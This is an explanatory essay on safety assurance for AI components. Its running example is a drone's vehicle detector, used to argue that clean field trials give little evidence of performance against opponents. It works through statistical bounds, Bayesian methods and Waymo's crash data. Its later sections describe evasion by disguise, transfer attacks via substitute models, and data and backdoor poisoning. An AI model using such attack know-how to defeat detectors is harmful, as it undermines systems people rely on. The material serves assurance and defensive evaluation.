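# Field tests and adversarial tests of AI components: why success in ordinary trials does not establish safety against an opponent

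## What is tested, and what an assurance case claims

A field test tries a working system in the conditions in which people expect to use it. In an adversarial test, somebody tries to make the system fail. For systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI), the two can give very different results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology survey of attacks, cites cases in which altered images led classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs and led self-driving cars to swerve into oncoming lanes. Such cases raise the question of how far a long run of successful field tests supports the claim that an AI system will work against an opponent. The answer matters to armed forces and to the makers of cars, spam filters and chatbots, whose products also meet people who want them to fail.

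### The component and the system around it

An AI component is one part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical example is an object detector, which is usually a neural network that takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score. Its developers train it on many images in which people have drawn the boxes. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is also an AI component when it is part of a product with search tools, filters and a human reviewer.

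Nobody can write a detailed specification for recognising an object in live video, so engineers use machine learning for this sort of task, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in a report on autonomous systems by the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In aviation or nuclear power, safety engineers check a design against a precise specification and can count on the same input giving the same output. By contrast, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers of modern AI discover what a model can do after they have trained it. Safety cases for AI therefore have to rely more on trials.

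*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides an AI-based system into subsystems, at least one of which contains an "AI/ML constituent". This is a bounded collection of hardware and software that includes the trained model and the ordinary code that prepares its input and processes its output. On a drone that looks for vehicles, the constituent would be the neural network, the code that resizes each camera frame and the code that discards low-confidence detections. The airframe, the radio link and the operator's screen lie outside it. This boundary matters because a component can fail without the system failing, for example if an operator notices a truck that the detector left unmarked. The system can also fail while the component works correctly, for example if the radio link drops.

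### A detector with a clean record

Suppose a test team flies 3,000 trials with a small drone that carries a camera and a vehicle detector. In each trial, the drone passes once over a site with a stationary or moving vehicle, and a reviewer compares the detector's output with the vehicle's known position. The detector marks the vehicle every time, and the team concludes that "the detector is reliable enough for operations".

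Nominal field tests are trials of the real system in ordinary, expected conditions, with nobody trying to make it fail. An example is a flight over a farm road at noon, with a delivery van parked below.

The trials are also independent. Three thousand video frames from a single flight over a single truck would fall far short of this. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists the conditions for a simple estimate of a failure rate: each trial is a fresh draw from the same range of situations, the software and its settings stay fixed, and the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred (called the "oracle" in software testing) is accurate. In the example, the team meets all of these conditions, so any remaining problem does not come from careless testing. The record covers only misses, not how often the detector marks something like a barn as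 a vehicle.

### Conditions, and how often they occur

The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the drone, these might be daylight, no fog or falling snow, and a height of 50 to 120 metres above roads and open fields. The term comes from driving automation. The definition in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) derives from the standard SAE J3016 and mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that usage differs between industries. Carmakers apply the term to the whole system, while EASA uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design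 domain" for the AI constituent, where developers need finer detail to choose training data.

A design domain draws a border around the conditions of use. It leaves open how often each condition inside the border comes up, and that is what the operational profile supplies: the probabilities with which different situations occur in use. One user of the drone might fly 95 per cent of passes over open road and 5 per cent along tree-lined lanes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language models, the profile takes the form of a list of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, one for each kind of demand. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the detector's miss rates for each kind, its overall miss rate is

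m = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … 

Suppose the detector misses one vehicle in 100,000 on open road and one in 1,000 under trees. The user with the 95-to-5 profile will see about one miss in 17,000 passes. A second user, who has the same detector and software but flies half of all passes along tree-lined lanes, will see about one in 2,000.

A reliability figure therefore applies to a component used in a particular way. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, include the profile in their method for estimating how often a trained classifier errs. They also include robustness evidence, meaning measurements of whether small changes to an input change the output. They consider an estimate without this evidence unconvincing, because machine learning is notoriously weak on robustness. The drone team's count of 3,000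 passes includes no such measurements.

Testers can also depart from the profile on purpose. In what Zhao calls debug testing, they go after hard or suspicious cases so that engineers can find and remove faults. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and ask whether its failure rate is tolerable. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving lesson and acceptance testing to a driving examination. Results from one do not convert easily into results for the other. In a study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. The drone's 3,000 passes are acceptance testing. A red team, meaning people or programs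 authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, does something closer to debug testing, and the number of weaknesses it finds is not a failure rate.

### When somebody wants a miss

An adversarial scenario is an operational situation in which someone chooses inputs or surroundings to make the system fail. For example, a truck crew that has noticed the drone might drape patterned netting over its truck before driving on. If the sun is shining, the road is open and the drone is at 80 metres, the scene lies wholly inside the operational design domain that the drone's makers specified. An early snowfall that blurs the outlines of vehicles might cause just as many misses, but engineers call that distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use that is not aimed at the system.

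"An opponent" is too vague to test against, so security engineers write a threat model, a description of what attackers want, what they know, what they can change, and how much time and money they have. For the drone, the threat model could be that the truck crew wants its truck to go unmarked, has never had access to the detector, can alter only the outside of its own vehicle, and has one afternoon and a few hundred euros.

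Vassilev and colleagues give standard names to most of these parts. An attacker of a predictive model may want to disrupt the service (an availability attack), make it give wrong answers (an integrity attack) or extract private information from it. The truck crew wants a wrong answer and plans to get it by changing the input to a finished model, which makes this an evasion attack. Other attackers corrupt the training data or source code long before the drone flies. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results. White-box attacks assume a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system holds up against the worst case.

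An adversarial test's result therefore depends on its threat model, much as a failure rate depends on an operational profile. A detector that copes with the crew's netting could still fail against a state laboratory that has captured a drone and copied its model.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers usually connect evidence like the drone team's to a conclusion with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. The practice has a long history in aerospace, rail and nuclear power, and the standards that now promote it include ISO 26262 for road vehicles and UL 4600 for autonomous products, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of such cases.

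Bloomfield and colleagues build their cases from three elements. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is factual material, such as a trial record. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Top-level claims of the form "the system is adequately safe" are too vague for any evidence to bear on them directly, so the writer of the case breaks them down into sub-claims until each one meets some evidence. A further "side claim" gives the reason why a particular step is sound. For the drone, a small case might look like this:

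| Part of the case | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | The detector is reliable enough for operations. |
| Sub-claim | In operations the detector will miss vehicles no more often than its user can accept. |
| Argument | The miss rate in the field trials is a good guide to the miss rate in operations. |
| Side claim | The trials resembled operations in every respect that affects misses. |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent field trials, no miss. |

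The argument depends almost entirely on the side claim, which is also the easiest part to leave unwritten. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their own outlines for brevity, but say that a real case would have to state and justify them.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. Some defeaters are reasons to believe the claim is false, such as a recording in which the drone passes over a truck and marks nothing. Others only weaken the support for the claim. If the team flew all 3,000 trials at two airfields, the detector might still be excellent, but the trials would be weaker evidence of how it performs elsewhere.

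The Adelard report contains a template assurance case for almost exactly this situation, in which a trained component classifies camera images, and a surveillance drone is one of the intended uses. The case rests on real and simulated trials and on the data, algorithm and training used to build the component. Its summary of defeaters includes faulty test equipment, too few trials, and trials that omit critical situations and edge cases, but not a person who manipulates the scene in front of the camera. Earlier in the report, Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that hostile actors may be present where the vehicle operates, but they leave the threats in a specific scenario to additional analysis. A reader who used the sensor template without that analysis would have a case that did not account for an opponent.

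According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical machines, the top claim should identify the system and model versions, the distribution of tasks, the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk, among other things. "Reliable enough for operations" includes none of these. A fuller claim could be "Version 2.1 of the detector, with this camera, in daylight over roads and open fields, misses at most one vehicle in 1,000 passes when nobody is trying to hide one." How well 3,000 clean trials support that number is a statistical question. A military customer would want to remove the condition that nobody is trying to hide a vehicle, but that would make it a different kind of claim. Zhao distinguishes reliability, the sustained performance of a service under stated conditions, from safety, which is freedom from intolerable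 harm, and from security, which is protection against threats that include deliberate attack. On that view, a reliability estimate can help support a safety or security argument only alongside an analysis of hazards or threats.

### Two statements of the problem

*Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss by Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), deals with military platforms that stay in service for decades while their software changes within days. One of its central questions is how an AI component tested in benign conditions behaves when an adversary tries to break it. They write that AI systems in defence face opponents, and that the conditions of real use can differ from those of the field tests, which can "undermine assurance arguments built on testing alone".

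That statement is modest and hard to dispute. The netted truck is a deviation of this sort, and the drone team's case rests on testing alone. In a later passage on simulation, Sofia and colleagues go further and say that developers who have validated a model only under nominal conditions have "no evidence" of its behaviour in the presence of an active adversary. The first statement allows the 3,000 trials to be partial evidence that needs other evidence beside it, but by the second they are no evidence at all once the truck crew unrolls its netting. The white paper argues both points in general terms and reports no measurements of its own. Fortiss also maintains testing software of the kind the paper recommends, so it has some stake in the matter. Whether "no evidence" is right or "not enough" would be fairer depends on what 3,000 clean trials establish and on what attackers have managed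 to do to real systems.

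## What field testing can show statistically

Suppose the drone's detector misses a fraction p of the vehicles it flies over. The probability that it makes no miss on one pass is 1 − p and, because the trials are independent, the probability that it makes none in n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it misses one vehicle in 1,000, the chance that it would produce the team's record of 3,000 passes without a miss is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent.

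To get a bound from this, the team has to decide how much luck it is prepared to rule out. The usual choice is 5 per cent, so the team looks for miss rates at which a clean record would have had a probability of 0.05 or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 clean trials to support a miss rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. It has 3,000. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. Supporting a miss rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 clean trials. If the detector had missed a single vehicle, the team would have needed about 4,740 passes to support the original claim.

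*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means that if the miss rate were worse than the bound, a clean record of this length would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the miss rate is below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the miss rate. A detector that misses one vehicle in 2,000 would have a clean record after 3,000 passes 22 per cent of the time, and one that misses one in 10,000 would have a clean record 74 per cent of the time, so the trials do little to distinguish the two.

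The record therefore has five more trials than it needs to support the claim that the detector misses at most one vehicle in 1,000 passes when nobody is trying to hide one. The user has to decide whether that is good enough. At that rate, a unit that flies 200 passes a day would miss a vehicle about every five days.

### One figure for a mixture of conditions

The bound applies to the operational profile that the trials sampled. If the team flew 95 per cent of its 3,000 passes over open road and 5 per cent along tree-lined lanes, only 150 passes were under trees. On their own, 150 clean passes support a miss rate below about 2 per cent. The trials therefore cannot rule out a detector that never misses in the open but misses 2 per cent of vehicles under trees. For a user who flies half of all passes along tree-lined lanes, that detector would miss about one vehicle in 100, which is ten times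 the bound for the profile used in the trials.

None of the trials used trucks under patterned netting, so the number of trials for that case is zero. Since (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every miss rate p, the formula does not exclude any miss rate, even 100 per cent. In this narrow statistical sense, Sofia and colleagues are right that nominal validation gives "no evidence" about an active adversary. Applying the results of the 3,000 trials to netted trucks requires a further premise that links the two situations.

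Testers whose sample doesn't match the mix of situations in use can correct for this by reweighting their results, if they know how often each situation occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines an image classifier that recognises cats better than dogs. A tester who uses mostly cats reports an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses mostly dogs reports 86 per cent. Both sets of results give 90.7 per cent when weighted by the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany.

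*CUBICS*, a method for tracking performance separately in each situation, comes with measurements on a real detector. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a recent model from the YOLO family of object detectors on a large collection of driving images, then counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images it found:

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Share found |
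| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

The overall figure rests on nearly 25,000 cases and has a very small margin of error, but it is a poor guide to how the detector performs in fog at dawn. The 22 foggy cases are also a poor guide, because they are compatible with a true share anywhere from roughly 8 to 45 per cent. Trucks in fog at night came up only once, and the detector missed that truck. Herd and colleagues conclude that an engineer should either keep the system out of such conditions or collect more data there. Even with no opponent involved, fog opened a gap of 40 percentage points that the overall figure hid.

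### Very low failure rates

The drone team was aiming for one miss in 1,000, which a few thousand trials can support. Cars are harder to test because fatal crashes are so rare per mile. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, a developer would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death, using the formula above. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

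Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the US research institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that developers of self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Harder questions require more miles. To show that a car is 20 per cent better than human drivers, for example, a developer would need about 5 billion miles, over which one would expect some deaths. In 2016 the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars went on sale.

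Aircraft engineers had faced a worse form of this problem earlier. The customary target for life-critical flight software is a failure probability of around one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a tester would have to wait over a million years to see one failure with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

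Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked two ways round this. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let them vote. This only reaches the target if the versions fail independently of one another, and no feasible experiment can establish that at such low failure rates. (Tests that run much faster than real use help with slow systems, but flight control software takes in ten or more inputs a second.)

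Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same conclusion in 1993. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems have to be so reliable that failure-free testing alone would take infeasibly long to give enough confidence in them. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". However, Ashmore (2014), writing from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. The drone detector's target is also modest, but the trials left out some conditions, and more trials of the same kind would leave them out too.

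### Starting from a partial belief

The zero-failure bound does not take into account what the team knew before the first flight. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge. The assessor starts with a probability for every possible miss rate (the prior), updates it with the trial results and calculates the probability that the miss rate is acceptable. However, hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when the trials contain no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on it. Treating every failure rate as equally likely beforehand is also an assumption, even though it seems neutral. In the driverless car example, this prior happens to give the same answer as the classical method to within one mile.

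Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior belief rather than a complete prior distribution. It then finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief. Zhao and colleagues developed a version of it for self-driving cars.

The assessor first states an engineering goal and a degree of belief that the developers have met it. Suppose the goal is a miss rate of at most ε = 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the developers have met it (θ = 0.9). The assessor needs to support a weaker claim, that the miss rate is at most p = 1 in 1,000.

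Infinitely many priors fit this belief. Zhao and colleagues prove that the one yielding the least confidence after a clean record puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at ε, where a detector that meets the goal is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p, where a detector that fails the claim is most likely to have one.

Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the assessor can claim after n clean trials:

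confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

It may help to imagine 100 detectors, 90 of them good and 10 bad. After 3,000 passes, about 67 of the good ones still have a clean record, and on average half of one bad one does. An assessor who sees a clean record can therefore be at least 99.3 per cent confident that the detector is one of the good ones. With weaker starting beliefs the result is quite different:

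| Belief before the trials that the goal is met | Confidence after 3,000 clean passes | Clean passes needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |
| 50% | 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 5,710 |

An assessor's confidence before testing also affects how much driving a car needs. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure before testing that a car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that it is as safe as a human driver, instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. No amount of driving will support a claim that the car is safer than the goal, because the assessor started with no belief about safety beyond that level.

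The drone team would need a basis for its 90 per cent prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior could rest on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. A vehicle detector has no equivalent subsystem. The team could cite simulations or experience with similar detectors, but I expect most outside assessors would start nearer the second row of the table than the first.

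### Carrying a clean record into a new context

How much a system's test record in one place counts in another depends on how sure the assessor is that the new place is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the safety claim there, and then moves to a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the car needs another 19 million miles without a death in the second city. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city, where it had no earlier record.

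This seemingly paradoxical result arises because the car could be nearly perfect in the first city and inadequate in the second. Every clean mile in the first city fits that explanation very well, so a long record there strengthens it along with the more welcome explanations. The assessor also has no separate belief that the car meets its goal in the second city, only a belief that links its performance in the two cities.

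*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the idea to a car that stays in one city while winter gives way to summer. Here the assessor does have a separate belief about each season, and is 80 per cent sure in each case that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in 10,000. The claim is again that it fails in at most one in 1,000. With 200 failure-free scenarios in summer and none in winter, the assessor can be at least 84.4 per cent confident of the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to about 89.9 per cent, and further winter scenarios raise it very little. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

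Even that rate of exchange assumes that the probability of failure per scenario is no greater in the new context than in the old. The assessor in the example is only 90 per cent sure of this, because adverse scenarios such as rain in poor light make up 9 per cent of summer driving but 14 per cent of winter driving.

Weather statistics can support such a belief because the weather does not change in response to the car. The drone team, however, faces truck crews who study the drone. The team's old context is a road on which nobody hides, and the new one is a road on which crews drape netting over their trucks. The assessor would have to believe that the detector misses netted trucks no more often than ordinary ones, and the 3,000 trials give no grounds for that. Records of past conditions can't establish how often trucks will be netted either, because the crews decide that. In Zhao and colleagues'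 version of the method, an assessor who is 90 per cent sure of the engineering goal, but at most 10 per cent sure that the new context is no worse, has a guaranteed confidence of zero, however long the clean record.

The assumption can still hold against some opponents. If, under the threat model, the enemy can jam the drone's radio link but cannot alter anything in front of the camera, the detector's miss rate should not change. The team would then be relying on the threat model and would need evidence that it is accurate.

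### What the log leaves out

Because the drone team's record covers only misses, a detector that drew a box around everything in view would also have passed all 3,000 trials.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how such gaps affect a reliability claim. Its example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). As long as it has not failed in either way, assessors need the same number of failure-free decisions for 95 per cent confidence, whether or not they distinguish the two kinds of failure in the log.

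After the first failure, the assessor's confidence depends on whether the log records the type of failure. If the log shows only that the monitor failed once, the assessor loses some confidence but can regain it with a further run of clean decisions. Suppose instead that the log shows the failure was a false negative, and that the assessor's only prior belief concerns the total failure rate. A sceptic can then argue that a good monitor would produce practically no false negatives, and that its rare failures would all be false positives. On that view, a single false negative shows that this monitor is not a good one. Guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no finite run of clean decisions restores it.

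Recovery becomes possible with evidence that each kind of failure has a floor, a rate below which no practical classifier gets. Even then, after a very long clean record, it can take about a thousand times as many decisions as an assessor would expect from the less detailed log. These are worst cases with illustrative targets, and Salako and Muhammad do not translate them into accidents on the road. They do show that an assessor who ignores the type of failure to be cautious can end up too optimistic.

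Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence at first rises as decisions without failures accumulate, but later falls towards zero. One would expect a very long run without failures from a reliable system, but also from an unreliable one that has been working through a long stretch of easy cases. The drone example assumes that trials are independent, but a real team that flew its passes in one dry month, over the same few roads, could not assume this.

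### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

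Companies like Waymo have to report crashes that ordinary drivers often don't, so the two records need adjusting before they can be compared. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require and the human ones from police records in the same areas. It leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes. Waymo's advantage also varies widely by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169.

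Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, reviewed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The results ranged from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

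This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often than people do in the places where they drive. The mileage is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but this is partly a coincidence, because RAND's figure assumes an unchanging car and no deaths, and its benchmark covers all American roads. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French news report, notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

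A crash rate can also leave out important problems. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that summary figures like these can give too little weight to rare situations, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Two episodes from December 2025 fit his description. Waymo recalled its software after cars had driven past stopped school buses, and later that month a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights and left Waymo cars stalled in the streets. By then the cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. A power cut affects every car in the area at once, so a hundred stalled cars are not a hundred independent failures. Stationary cars also seldom injure anyone, so the stalls barely affect the number of injuries per mile.

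## How an adversary changes the conditions of operation

The power cut that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco would have happened whether or not the cars could cope with dark traffic lights. Someone who knew about this weakness and wanted to block the streets could have switched off the lights deliberately, choosing when and how often the cars faced the same conditions.

### Ordinary, rare, shifted and adversarial conditions

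Ordinary conditions, like the delivery van on a farm road at noon, come up all the time in use. Rare conditions belong to the same operational profile but seldom come up. Suppose farmers throw netting over one truck in 10,000 to hold down a load of hay. There is a 74 per cent chance that the drone team's 3,000 trials include no such truck, so the team may never learn that the detector misses all of them. Because these trucks are so rare, however, missing them all would add only one in 10,000 to the overall miss rate.

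Conditions have shifted when the profile has changed for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as the unit moving to a region with different trucks. Some shifts are slow and hard to notice. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, mentions dirt on sensors, gradual changes in the landscapes that satellites photograph, and updates to a sensor's software.

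An adversary chooses situations in which the detector fails. A crew that learns that the detector has trouble with netting can put a net on every truck it drives. The rarity of netted trucks in ordinary use still makes the weakness hard for testers to find, but it no longer limits the damage.

Symbols make the differences easier to see. The detector is f, a situation is x, and the loss in that situation is ℓ(f, x). In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, so the expected loss is the miss rate. P(x) is the probability of situation x in the trials, and Q(x) is its probability elsewhere. A is the set of changes the threat model allows the opponent to make, and a(x) is the situation after a change a in A.

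| Quantity | Formula | For the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss under the tested distribution | Σ P(x) ℓ(f, x) | Miss rate on the roads where the team flew |
| Expected loss under another fixed distribution | Σ Q(x) ℓ(f, x) | Miss rate on the same roads in winter |
| Worst loss over a permitted set of changes | Σ P(x) max ℓ(f, a(x)), taking the maximum over all a in A | Miss rate if every crew used the best permitted disguise for its truck |
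| Loss when the opponent chooses after observing the system | Σ P(x) ℓ(f, c(f, x)), where c(f, x) is the situation after the change the opponent picks | Miss rate if crews used the best disguise they had managed to find |

Ordinary and rare conditions share the first formula, because a rare situation is just one with a small P(x). Testers can estimate the first two quantities by sampling. The third requires a search, and a search that finds nothing bad may have missed the worst change. The fourth can be no higher than the third, since real opponents have limited time and knowledge. It is awkward because f appears in it twice, so a new version of the detector also changes which situations the opponent will pick.

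Suppose the crews can buy two kinds of net. Net A defeats the detector 50 per cent of the time and net B 45 per cent. The engineers retrain the detector on pictures of net A, which cuts its miss rate for that net to 2 per cent but leaves its miss rate for net B unchanged. If they repeated the test with net A, they would measure a 25-fold improvement. A crew that hasn't heard about the update and still uses net A will succeed 2 per cent of the time, and one that picks a net at random will succeed 23.5 per cent of the time. A crew that tries both nets against the new version will choose net B and succeed 45 per cent of the time, so the retraining has reduced that crew's success rate by only five percentage points, from 50 per cent.

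Average and worst-case robustness also differ in measurements on real models. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested leading image classifiers against several kinds of small change to the input and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between the two. In an earlier experiment that Talluri reviews, researchers tried nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the attacker could choose the worst of these attacks for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

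### From 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent

The drone team's trials support a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent when nobody is hiding a vehicle. Let q be the share of encounters in which a crew uses netting, and s the share of those in which the netting works. Then the miss rate can be as high as

(1 − q) × 0.001 + q × s

If crews use netting in 1 per cent of encounters and it defeats the detector half the time, the miss rate is 0.00099 + 0.005, or about 0.6 per cent. If other crews copy them and netting appears in 40 per cent of encounters, the miss rate rises to about 20 per cent. For a unit that flies 200 passes a day, the ordinary bound of 0.1 per cent meant one miss every five days, while the two new rates mean about one a day and 40 a day. The detector and its record of 3,000 trials without a miss are the same in each case.

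Those trials provide evidence about the first term only. The team could measure s by borrowing some netting and flying over covered trucks, but the crews determine q, and they will use netting more if it works. If netting succeeds 50 per cent of the time, using it in only one encounter in 500 is enough to double the 0.1 per cent miss rate.

Good figures for q are scarce in any field. Talluri notes that no studies follow attacks on AI systems in everyday use. The NIST survey by Vassilev and colleagues gives two partial counts. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which verified the identity of benefit claimants for US states, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some of them with masks, deepfakes or videos of other people. That count leaves out attempts that nobody noticed. For the second count, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked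 as uncertain, and found that 100 of them, about 2 per cent, were deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. Pages that fooled the detector completely are missing from this count because they would not have been marked as uncertain.

A miss rate also counts every truck equally. Crews will save their best netting for the cargo they most want to hide, so the misses will be concentrated among the trucks that the drone's user most wants to find. Giving those trucks a larger loss ℓ in the formulas corrects for this, but the team then needs to know what the trucks are carrying.

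### Failures that repeat, spread and change

Netting that hides trucks from a drone half the time could do so in two ways. Each pass over a netted truck could be a fresh coin toss, or half the nets could work on every pass and the other half never. If the drone makes three passes over the same truck, the chance that it misses every time is 12.5 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. In the second case, a crew that can tell which nets work will throw the others away, and then extra passes don't help the drone at all. Ordinary misses seldom persist like this, because the cause, such as haze or an awkward angle, has often gone by the next pass.

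Sending more drones doesn't help much either if they all carry the same detector, because they share its weaknesses and a net that works against one should work against the rest. Buying a different detector gives only partial protection. According to NIST, an attacker can often develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real target, because separately trained models tend to learn similar boundaries between categories.

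The failure rate also changes over time, rising as a trick spreads, falling when engineers fix the weakness, and perhaps rising again when somebody finds another trick. The National Academies expect attacks on AI systems to follow the pattern of the early 2000s, when attacks on networked computers evolved rapidly before defenders developed a fuller set of countermeasures. Even a trial that includes attacks therefore shows only how the system performed against the opponents of that time.

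### Attacks before and after the trials

The truck crew's netting is an evasion attack, but other attacks begin while the developers are still collecting data. NIST sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they occur, and the stage strongly affects whether field trials can reveal them.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker does | Would ordinary trials reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability poisoning | Training | Corrupts data so that the model gets worse at everything | Usually |
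| Targeted poisoning | Training | Corrupts data so that the model errs on a few chosen inputs | Only if a trial includes one of them |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training, then use | Trains the model to err whenever a certain pattern appears | Only if the pattern appears in a trial |
| Evasion | Use | Changes the input to a finished model | No, because nobody changes the input in these trials |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries the model to learn its design or parameters | No, because it causes no misses |

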